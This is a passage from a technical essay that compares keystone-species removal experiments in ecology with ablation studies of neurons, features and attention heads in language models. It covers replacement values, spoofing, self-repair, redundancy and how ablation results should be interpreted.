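Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, that massive activations keep a model's activity away from points where a small change in the input would switch parts of the network on or off. In language models, the rise of massive activations during training closely tracked the models' resistance to small adversarial changes in their input, but something else in training could have caused both.

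### Keystone or dominant?

The effect of Ji's neurons is certainly large. Whether it is also disproportionate, as the ecological definition requires, depends on what counts as abundance.

The community importance of massive activations depends heavily on how abundance is measured. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues count four among about 40,000 activations in one short text, or 0.01%. If total failure of the model counts as an effect of 1, their community importance by count is about 10,000. But based on the reported magnitudes, those four make up more than 96% of the sum of squared activations. By that measure, their community importance is about 1, the same as that of a dominant species such as a forest tree.

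Ji's neurons are probably somewhere in between. They are a tiny share of all neurons, but the search picked them because they are among the most active. Ji and colleagues do not report their share of total activity. If each of the 90 were 100 times as active as a typical neuron, they would account for about 0.7% of the activity, and their community importance would be about 140. If each were 1,000 times as active, their community importance would be about 15. Their effect could therefore still be out of proportion to their activity, but by far less than their 0.0072% share of neurons suggests.

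Researchers also disagree on what to count as a neuron, which makes shares by count less reliable. Qin's figures imply about 226 million neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas Ji counts 1.2 million in one of the same size. This is another reason to prefer shares by activity, the closer counterpart of biomass.

These neurons are more like giant kelp than starfish in that ranking units by activity puts them at the top. They therefore don't support the argument that ranking by activity hides what matters and, if anything, count against its strongest version, since some of the largest known ablation effects in language models come from removing highly active neurons.

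They also can't refute the argument, because the search considered only neurons that were highly active on all four prompts. It would have missed a neuron with low activity but a large effect, and one that mattered only for programming. The search shows that some very active neurons are indispensable, but not how many seemingly inactive ones are.

A result from Qin and colleagues seems to support the argument. In three large models, masking up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation magnitude raised perplexity only modestly compared with masking the sets of three to seven neurons that their own method picked. The difference from Ji's result may come from how the two groups ranked neurons. Ji ranked them within each matrix, whereas a single ranking of the whole network could fill up with neurons from the few layers where all activations are large. Qin's own method also depends on activity.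 It adds noise to the input and picks the neurons whose activations change most, which is likely to favour neurons with large activations.

Ranking by gradient did even worse in Qin's test. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients become unreliable for large interventions, since setting a very large number to zero is about as large as an ablation can be.

### What total collapse reveals about function

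A collapse shows that the model needs something about the masked neurons to work normally, but not what those neurons do. After removing starfish, Paine could infer that species competed for space by seeing which ones spread and which declined. When a model scores zero on everything, there is no such pattern. Two sets of neurons with different roles could produce the same four zeros, and because no score can fall below zero, the benchmarks cannot show which set mattered more.

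Milder or more selective interventions are more informative. When Apple's researchers removed a super weight, the model became much more likely to output common words such as "the" and less likely to output words with specific content. They infer that super weights help to suppress common words. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of their critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by different factors. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 6.1 when they halved the activations, to 26 when they reversed the sign, and to about 3.9 million when they set them to zero. Later layers therefore seem to depend more on those activations being large than on their sign.

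Ji and colleagues also replaced activations with typical values, as Sun and colleagues had done, but got the opposite result. When they held the 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at their average over an answer, or at their value on the answer's first token, all four scores still fell to zero. They conclude that the model relies on the exact value at each token. They may be right, which would mean that keystone neurons do more than supply a constant. But they averaged over the answer's tokens, and massive activations occur mostly on the input's starting token, so the average could be a poor substitute there. They did not check whether their neurons produce massive activations.

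They also replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix. Perplexity on web text rose to about 3,600, compared with 522 when they set the neurons to zero. Some of the harm must therefore come from the wrong signal the random neuron introduces, not just from the loss of the original.

A collapse after ablation also does not show that a model's abilities are stored in the ablated neurons. Ji and colleagues trained two Llama models on maths problems while changing only the keystone neurons. The larger model's maths score rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, or eight more correct answers in 500, and the smaller model's rose from 23.6% to 29.8%. Training all the weights improved the smaller model less and made the larger one much worse. Ji and colleagues did not compare these results with training an equal number of random neurons.

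Subramanian and colleagues did include a random control when they trained individual weights in OLMo-1B. Training 4,096 random weights raised the model's score on the science test from 61% to 64%, while training only the 4,096 largest, which include its super weights, reduced it to 26%, about chance. These results do not directly contradict Ji's, because Ji studied whole rows and columns. Still, a small gain from training a chosen set is weak evidence that the set is special until researchers have also trained a random one.

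## What a single removal or ablation measures

When Sun and colleagues set four numbers in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model stopped working. When they set the same four to their average values, it worked as before. Both results are correct, because they measure different things. A removal shows how much a stated outcome, in a stated setting, depends on a unit compared with whatever takes its place. For a network, the effect of a unit $u$ is

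$$\text{effect} = \text{average over the texts } x \text{ in } D \text{ of } \big[\, M(x \text{ with } u \text{ set to } r) - M(x)\, \big] .$$

Here $M$ is the outcome measure, $D$ is the set of texts, and $r$ is the replacement value. In a shore experiment, the counterparts are the community trait, the place and time, and the condition of the plot after the species is removed. Changing any of them can change the measured effect, so the claim "this feature matters" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

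### What takes the unit's place

Zero has an obvious meaning for a species, because a shore can have no starfish, but it has no such meaning for most units in a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that nothing is special about an activity of zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value to the model. Later layers learned to work with the values a unit took during training, which may never have included zero. SAE features are an exception, since each is zero on most tokens, though perhaps not in texts where the features that usually occur with it are active.

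Researchers therefore use several other replacements. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average over some body of text. This treats the average as neutral, but the unit may never take that value. For example, a unit that is 0 half the time and 20 the other half has an average of 10. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another, randomly chosen text. The unit does take this value in practice, but it may carry misleading information about the current text. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searches for the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

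In an invented example, a unit has an activity of 10 on every token. A later neuron adds this to a signal $s$ from elsewhere, subtracts 10, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; u + s - 10) .$$

The signal is 3 in passages about the sea and 0 in all others. With $u = 10$, the neuron outputs the signal unchanged. If a researcher sets $u$ to zero, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere, because even $3 - 10$ is negative. The model can no longer use the signal, so $u$ looks vital. The other three methods make $u$ look irrelevant, because its mean is 10, resampling also gives 10, and no constant does less harm than 10.

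The model depends on the unit's output of 10, but that output carries no information about the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting a component's activity into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

This affects rankings as well as single results. Because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, the average squared change in a unit's activity is a rough guide to its effect, if later layers are equally sensitive to every unit. Here it is for three invented units:

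| Unit | Activity | Set to zero | Set to mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Always 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying | 8 on half the tokens, 12 on the rest | 104 | 4 | 8 |
| Rare | 10 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

Zero ablation ranks the constant unit far above the rare one, while the other methods rank the constant unit last. The rare unit scores about the same under zero and mean ablation because its mean is close to zero. Zero ablation thus favours units that are abundant in the sense that their activity is always high. If a study using zero ablation finds that the most active units matter most, the method may account for part of that result.

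Real models behave much as the example suggests. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on units that language models use for grammar. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activity was close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. The choice of method also made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which removed five attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention, from Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on a set of maths problems fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap well within the variation between samples.

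Li and Janson separate two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the text, which is the loss a researcher usually wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model processes the text as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. An optimal constant deletes as much information as zero does, since neither depends on the text, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing.

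Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. By their reasoning, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted zero value rather than from the loss of the component.

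An optimal constant can also understate a unit's role, because it is fitted to the test sentences. Suppose a unit signals that a sentence is about who gave something to whom. It would have the same value on every sentence in Li and Janson's test, so the optimal constant would preserve the signal and the unit would appear to do nothing. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the average comes only from the test sentences. Detecting such a unit would require a reference set that includes other kinds of text.

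### Damage from the manipulation itself

An ablated network can enter states that it never reaches on ordinary text. All the components of a language model read from and add to the same list of numbers for each token, so changing one can disrupt others that don't normally depend on it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a model cut down to the parts needed for a task had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. This is probably because zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can disrupt later components that are relevant.

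Adding random noise can have similar effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, damaged a sentence by adding noise to the key name or swapping it for another plausible one. They then restored one component at a time to its original activity to see how much of the right answer returned. With noise, a few middle layers of GPT-2 XL stood out as the place where the model recalls facts, with a peak two to five times as high as with swapped names. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head that normally helps with the task appear to hurt performance. The head reads names directly, and noise largely erased its usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping because the altered sentence is still an ordinary one.

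Field experiments have the same difficulty, because a cage that keeps a predator out also shades the rock and slows the water. So Menge's group compared fully fenced plots with partly fenced ones.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a control of this kind for networks that classify images. They mainly studied MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with blocks of another design, called Mamba. They ablated a block by replacing its output with its mean, and recorded how this changed the network's activity. In the control, they added a change of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its values among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. If the real ablation did no more harm than the shuffled change, the damage came from disturbing the network at that point and not from losing what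 the block computes.

In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled versions did almost the same harm. Ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the difference between real and shuffled, averaged over blocks, lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The same test showed differences of up to 4.2 points in one attention-only network and 1.0 in another. The difference in MambaVision is small partly because losing any one block does so little damage. When Kousar and Zia scaled the differences by the total damage, MambaVision's accuracy results looked much like those of one of the attention-only networks.

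They also found that the positions of attention blocks were several times more sensitive to a disturbance of the same size than the positions of Mamba blocks. Within each stage of this network, attention blocks always come after Mamba blocks. Someone comparing ordinary ablations could therefore conclude that attention contributes more, when part of the difference is that later positions are more sensitive.

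A simpler control is to ablate randomly chosen units. In the grammar study, replacing the selected units with their means lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, and doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the first drop is not evidence about grammar.

The SAE features that Delisle and Tan traced to accidents of training show how removing a feature can create the importance it appears to have. Suppose two features contribute (1, 3) and (1, −3) to a model's activity, for a total of (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −3), a squared error of $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. Removing both leaves (0, 0), a squared error of only 4. Each feature looks important when removed alone because the other's second component is no longer cancelled.

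Whether such features top the ranking depends on the replacement. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features under several replacement rules and checked what share of the top 50 recurred in another training run. The share was 5.5% under zero ablation, 4% under mean ablation, and 4% when they drew replacements from all of a feature's values, including zeros. It was 83% when they changed a feature only where it was active and drew replacements only from its active values. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 39.5%, 39.5%, 8% and 96.5%. Recurrence is probably highest under the last rule because a typical active value leaves most of the cancellation in place. That rule is also a milder test, since it preserves the fact that the feature is active and removes only the information in its exact strength.

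Mean ablation solved this problem for the constant unit, but it does not solve it here. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation lowers the 10 to 1, which is almost as large a change as setting it to 0, and raises the other nine tokens from 0 to 1.

Some manipulations remove less than they appear to. The oil spill around Knight Island, for example, left many otters alive. Li and Janson call adding noise to a unit a partial ablation, because the noisy value still carries some information about the original.

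Plots on a shore are also open, so animals can enter and leave. A small plot can overstate the effect of removal on animals that walk away, as the chitons did at Mukkaw Bay, because they count as lost even though they survive. It can also understate the effect on species whose larvae arrive from shores that still have the predator. That supply might shrink if the whole coast lost its starfish. An ablated network has no surroundings that could resupply a missing feature.

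### The outcome and the setting

The diversity of a mussel bed can rise or fall when starfish disappear, depending on which species the researcher counts. The measured effect of ablating part of a network can likewise depend on whether the researcher uses the average loss, the change in output probabilities, the lead of one word over another, or the score on a task.

A component that makes the right answer less likely can be obvious in one of these measures and hard to see in another. Suppose a damaged sentence leaves the right answer with a probability of 2%. Restoring a helpful component raises the answer's score by 1 point relative to the alternatives, which raises its probability to 5.3%. Restoring a harmful one lowers the score by 1 point and the probability to 0.7%. The effects on the score are equal and opposite, but the helpful component changes the probability more than twice as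 much. Zhang and Nanda saw this in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads the model uses for the "Mary and John" sentences, including two that make the right name less likely. With swapped names, both heads stood out when Zhang and Nanda measured the lead in score, but only one did when they measured probability.

With noise instead of swapped names, switching from probability to the lead in score also changed which helpful heads stood out. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, they detected none using probability and one using the lead in score. The replacement value can also affect the results. On the same kind of sentence, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well single ablations found heads that compensate when others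 fail, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.603 when the replacement value was zero and 0.753 when it was the mean.

A change in loss can also mean only that the model is less confident. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right class from 80% to 72%, the loss rises by 0.105 nats, but the model still gives the right answer. Kousar and Zia found that some blocks in MambaVision differed from their shuffled controls by up to about 0.1 nats, but not in how highly the network ranked the right class. They concluded that these blocks affected the network's confidence more than its evidence for the answer.

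The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing activity with values from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that handle the landmark, while using values from the Italian version of the sentence reveals those that register the language. Neither comparison will find a component that represents "the answer is a place", because that is true of both prompts in each pair. Such an experiment supports conclusions only about the kind of prompt it used.

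Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found between 695 and 2,529 SAE features in each of three models whose activity rose with how story-like a text was, and ablated each model's set together. On 394 held-out texts, the ablation increased the loss more for more story-like texts, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.86. Ablating random sets of the same size showed almost no such relation. In the two larger models, ablating the story features impaired completing stories and answering questions about them more than random ablation did, but did no comparable harm on elementary science questions. A researcher who tested only the science questions could have concluded that these features hardly matter.

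The random sets are a weak comparison because they came from the whole dictionary, where most features are active on few tokens and removing them changes little. Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control when they ablated features involved in copying and rule-following in Gemma-2-2B, comparing each set with 20 others whose features were active about as often and as strongly. In one task, the model had to give the label the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Frequency and strength of activation therefore can't explain the difference.

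That result concerns sets of features on a fixed task. The same researchers also removed single features in up to 64 contexts each and scored how similar the directions of the effects were, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite.

Suppose removing a feature raises the score of "yes" by 3 points in half of the contexts and lowers it by 3 points in the other half. The average effect is zero, so a ranking by average would put the feature last, although it has a large effect every time. Hoang and colleagues found features whose effects pointed both ways along a single line, 12 of them in one SAE, none in another and 2 in the third. These were rare, but so were features with one consistent direction. Among features tied to the country a city belongs to, only 5 of 7,715 had one consistent direction in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Between 14% and 36% had effects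 confined to a few directions, and most of the rest had no pattern that the method could identify.

These counts depend on the researchers' thresholds for calling a pattern consistent, and all the tests used one layer of one small model. Still, such variation can change a ranking. If a feature helps copy words, its rank among features that promote "apple" depends on how many test prompts mention apples.

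### One-off and sustained removal

Ecologists call a single disturbance a pulse and a continuing one a press. Paine's removal was a press, since he kept the strip clear. If he had cleared it only once, starfish from the neighbouring rock could have moved back in, and the experiment would have measured how quickly the shore recovers. The wasting disease fell between the two, because young starfish soon began to replace the dead ones, and predation was slowly recovering while the mussels spread.

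The result also depends on how long the experimenter waits before measuring. At Mukkaw Bay, someone who stopped after three months would have concluded that starfish hold back barnacles rather than mussels. Brown and Heske would have reported that desert rodents had little effect on the vegetation if they had stopped after a few years. But a longer wait also gives other causes more time to affect the result, such as the heatwave that followed the starfish die-off.

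In a network, the researcher must similarly choose whether to ablate a unit on one token or on all of them, and how much of the output to examine. Hoang and colleagues removed their copying features only at the last token of the prompt and checked the next word. Ji and colleagues silenced neurons while the model wrote whole answers. If an ablation raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per token, the difference is almost invisible on a single token, but over an answer of 500 tokens the chance of avoiding any such mistake falls from about 61% to 8%. A unit can look unimportant in a test of the next word and essential in a test of long answers. If the model also picks its words partly at random, even two unmodified runs will differ, so the researcher needs several runs with and without the ablation to know how much of the difference it caused.

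### Dependence and function

Even a well-controlled removal shows only that an outcome depends on a unit, not what the unit does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari game console. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

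Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others, at most 385, stopped just one game. In many lesion studies, researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal loses without it. By the same reasoning, these transistors would be specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Each transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game needs it only if the game uses that operation in a way that depends on that transistor.

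Suppose a transistor passes on the carry when an addition exceeds the chip's eight bits. If only Donkey Kong performs such an addition while starting, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. Testing more games would probably reveal others that fail, but the list of failures would not show that the transistor is used for addition. A better experiment would have the chip repeat one operation, as Jonas and Kording suggest, because a failure is easier to interpret when the behaviour requires only one thing. Their outcome measure was also crude, since they recorded only whether a game started.

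The researchers also recorded activity and found that some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they knew that these transistors had no direct connection with that brightness. Both recording activity and removing parts suggested functions that the chip's designers never gave it.

The same mistake is possible with a language model. Its designers, unlike a chip's, did not assign functions to its parts, so a feature could turn out to be specific to programming or to stories. But if ablating a feature harms only the model's programming, the feature may represent something about code, or it may keep track of open brackets, which also occur in ordinary prose but matter less there. The same uncertainty applies to the story features of Liu and colleagues. Many of the descriptions that other researchers had generated for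 these features concerned grammar and syntax, and ablating the features linked to "world building" did not affect world building more than other aspects of the stories.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a parable about a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those with faulty displays and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She has correctly identified a necessary part and can go on to map the others, but she still can't say how a computer produces a picture.

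Paine's removal experiment showed that other species depended on the starfish. He could also explain this dependence because he had watched how starfish and predatory snails feed, and so knew why the snails could not take over the starfish's role.

Knowing where a model depends on something may not show where to change it. Kousar and Zia cite a 2023 study by Hase and others, which found that the layer where interventions locate a fact in a language model does not predict which layer is best to edit when changing that fact.

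### What adding a unit can show

Removing a unit shows whether the system needs it, while adding or restoring the unit shows whether it is enough to produce the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two results can differ. Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components A and B both supply their signals. Removing either one breaks the answer, so both are necessary. If the input is damaged so that neither signal is present, restoring A alone does not bring back the answer, because B is still missing. If either signal were enough, restoring A would bring back the answer, but removing A would have no effect as long as B could act as a backup.

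A test of sufficiency can also mislead. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination and promotes "Prize". Restoring only that neuron's original activity brings back the answer, but that activity already reflects what the head copied, so it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron recognises the phrase without the head.

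Adding a unit is a useful check on removing one because the two have different side effects, as the experiments that added starfish to a shore showed. Adding also works when there is nothing to remove, such as when a feature is inactive on the test texts. By adding different amounts, a researcher can see whether the response rises steadily or starts only above some level, which complete removal can't show. For example, an ecologist who increased otter numbers in steps would learn how many otters it takes for kelp to begin to return.

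We may still learn little about normal conditions from the result. Pushing a feature far above its usual range can produce effects that it never has in ordinary use. Kousar and Zia also cite work by Makelov and others in which an intervention changed a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, although the model had been using a different one. Similarly, adding a predator to a shore where it has never lived would show what it can do there, but not what has kept the shore as it is.

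## Compensation, redundancy and removing several things at once

Removing a species or component may change nothing either because it had little effect or because something else took over its role. A single removal can't distinguish these cases, so a null result doesn't show that the unit is unimportant. Ecologists have seen compensation fail, partly succeed, arrive decades late and then break down.

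### Substitutes on the shore

Predatory snails multiplied on the strip where Paine removed the starfish, but they did not make up for the loss because they open so little space. Paine thought they slowed the mussels' takeover without preventing it. In Costa Rica he found rocks with 75 to 125 snails per square metre but few species.

The wasting disease allowed another predatory starfish to become more common. Kay, Gehman and Harley (2019), in *Reciprocal abundance shifts of the intertidal sea stars*, followed two starfish species in Burrard Inlet, British Columbia, from 2007 to 2017. Ochre starfish became fewer and smaller, while *Evasterias troschelii* went from fairly rare to the most numerous starfish between the tide marks. In the laboratory, *Evasterias* caught the disease less readily. The two species eat some of the same prey, so *Evasterias* may have replaced part of the lost predation,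 but counting starfish does not show how many mussels they eat. *Evasterias* also increased on underwater reefs off Oregon after the outbreak, but it was nearly absent there again by 2019 (Oregon Marine Reserves, 2022).

Crabs may be better substitutes. Hull and Bourdeau (2017), in *Can crabs kill like a keystone predator?*, removed the starfish from a partly sheltered shore in northern California and fixed clumps of 66 mussels low on the rock. After 16 days, all the mussels in caged plots were alive, compared with 26% of those in open plots. Shell fragments and claw marks on wax models of snails suggested that large crabs had eaten the missing mussels. In the laboratory, crabs ate almost 25 times as many mussels per day as starfish did for the same body weight.

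Every plot in this experiment lacked starfish, so the experiment can't show whether crabs ate more mussels once the starfish were gone. Ochre starfish were already scarce there, with only three adults to remove, yet no mussels grew at the lowest level surveyed. Crabs may have been keeping that rock clear all along. If so, removing the starfish alone would have had little effect, even if starfish could have kept the rock clear without crabs.

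### Kangaroo rats and a late arrival

The longest record comes from the desert near Portal, Arizona, where Brown and Heske also studied how vegetation responds to the loss of rodents. Since 1977, researchers there have fenced plots and cut holes in the fences, either large enough for every rodent or too small for kangaroo rats, the largest seed-eating rodents on the site. For almost 20 years, the smaller species did not use the food that the kangaroo rats left. *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization* (Ernest and Brown, 2001) reports that a pocket mouse new to the site then compensated "almost completely", and dates the change to 1995.

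Diaz and Ernest (2021), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, date the mouse's establishment to 1996–97 and follow the plots to January 2020. They estimated each trapped animal's energy use from its weight and defined compensation as

$$\text{compensation} = \frac{S_E - S_C}{K_C} .$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_C$ are the energy that small seed-eaters use on plots without and with kangaroo rats, and $K_C$ is what the kangaroo rats use on the control plots. Suppose a control plot uses 100 units of energy, 70 by kangaroo rats and 30 by small species. If the small species use 70.6 units where kangaroo rats are missing, compensation is 40.6 / 70, or 58%. These are roughly the figures for the middle period:

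| Period | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on control plots | Compensation | Total energy use without kangaroo rats, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 92% | 18% | 30% |
| 1997–2010 | About 70% | 58% | 71% |
| 2010–2020 | About 70% | 28% | 50% |

The 58% is well short of "almost completely", perhaps because Ernest and Brown were writing a few years after the mouse arrived, while Diaz and Ernest averaged over more than twelve years. After 2010 the mouse became scarce and no longer substituted for the kangaroo rats. Its share of energy use on the plots without them fell from 72% to 26%. Diaz and Ernest suggest that the site was marginal habitat for a mouse that prefers shrubs, and that low plant growth and drought may have triggered its decline.

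Kangaroo rats were missing from the same plots throughout, but their absence reduced energy use by 70% in the first period, 29% in the second and 50% in the third. Compensation does not explain all of this variation, because its levels in the first and last periods, 18% and 28%, were not statistically distinguishable. The loss was smaller in the last period than in the first because kangaroo rats had come to use less of the energy on the control plots, so removing them took away less.

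### Self-repair in language models

A trained network cannot gain new components, so any compensation comes from the ones it already has and happens within a single run of the model. Researchers call this self-repair.

Researchers first noticed this compensation in the "Mary and John" sentences, where three attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later found that removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 points to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 points. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

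McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw something similar with whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one layer in a model recalling facts, another compensated. Some late layers also suppressed whichever answer was currently most likely, and did so less when an earlier layer stopped promoting it. The models were trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, rewarding a network for having backups, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

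*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single heads on general text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5 points and ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In a million tokens run through Pythia-1B, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it rarely made up for the whole direct effect. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

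They traced perhaps 30% of it to a step that does not replace the missing head. Before computing its scores, the model divides the numbers in its final list by a measure of how large they are. Removing a head usually makes this measure smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the ablation appears to lower the score by 0.21, less than half the direct effect.

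Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons cancel less. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later units already oppose a component in the undamaged model, and that ablating the component stops this opposition rather than switching on a backup. In an invented example, a core neuron adds 4 points to the right answer's lead, a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever the core adds, and the rest of the model adds 5. The lead is 5 + 4 − 1.6 = 7.4. Without the core it is 5, a fall of 2.4 points instead of 4. The 1.6-point difference comes from the counterweight no longer subtracting, though it can look like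 a backup taking over.

A complete ablation can't distinguish these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the core in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the core weakens past some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons' activity from its value on a true statement towards its value on a matching false statement, or the reverse.

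Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the core could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the response at two steps in between fairly well. Another smooth curve might have predicted it equally well, because those two steps lay inside the fitted range, but a sudden switch would not have. The study covered one task and one output token, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth, so 52 out of 68 doesn't show how common counterweights are in general.

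They also attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures need not conflict, because deleting an activity can shrink the list of numbers, whereas replacing it with its value on an opposite statement does not.

Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach ten heads in GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" sentences. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* partly fit this picture, because they were already contributing 0.57 points before the removal and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the three main heads. These results do not rule out units elsewhere that are dormant until another fails.

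A small ablation effect means different things under the two kinds of compensation. In the counterweight example, the core contributes only 2.4 points once the rest of the model has responded, and 4 overstates its contribution. With a real backup, the small effect hides a role that either of two units can fill. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that an ablation score is measured after the network has already partly compensated for the damage.

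### Two units, either of which is enough

In the extreme case, two units can each produce the whole output alone. Here is that case beside the opposite one, in which the output needs both:

| Units removed | Output if either is enough | Output if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two components together provide 10 units of some function. If either is enough, removing one alone has no effect, so the single effects add up to 0, but removing both loses all 10. If both are necessary, removing either one loses all 10, so the single effects add up to 20, while the joint effect is still 10. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which is +10 in the first case and −10 in the second. Removing only one component at a time can't reveal it, however carefully it is done. Birds and fruit bats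 on a Pacific island could be a pair of the first kind, since either may be able to carry the large seeds.

A common test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. If two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, then by this test neither rock was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as involving causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that interpretability methods based on ablation probably miss more components than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many.

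Backups are closer to preemption, in which one cause operates and stops another from operating. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* holds that ablation would find the operating cause but not the backup. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) holds that it would find neither. The result depends on how well the backup compensates. Removing the three main heads in GPT-2 lowers performance by 0.28 points, so ablation detects them but understates their importance. If the backup compensated perfectly, ablation would detect nothing.

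The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed solving this by holding part of the situation fixed during the test. Suppose a bank refuses women outright and checks credit only for men. Alice has bad credit and the bank refuses her. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her anyway, so changing only her gender doesn't change the outcome. But if we also hold fixed the fact that she failed no credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. Her gender was therefore a cause of the refusal.

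The network version of this test is to freeze the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main heads while holding the eight known backups at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57 points, bringing the total loss to about 0.85, three times the loss from removing the main heads alone.

Some units appear to back each other up only because of the measure used. Suppose the right answer leads by 9 points and two independent units contribute 5 each. Removing either leaves a lead of 4, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both leaves −1, so it answers wrongly. Judged by accuracy, each unit seems to compensate for the other, even though each removal lowers the lead by 5 points whether or not the other unit is present, which means there is no interaction in the lead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that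 accuracy is coarse near its ceiling. A null result can also come from a coding mistake, since intervening at the wrong point in the model may ablate the wrong quantity.

### Counting the combinations

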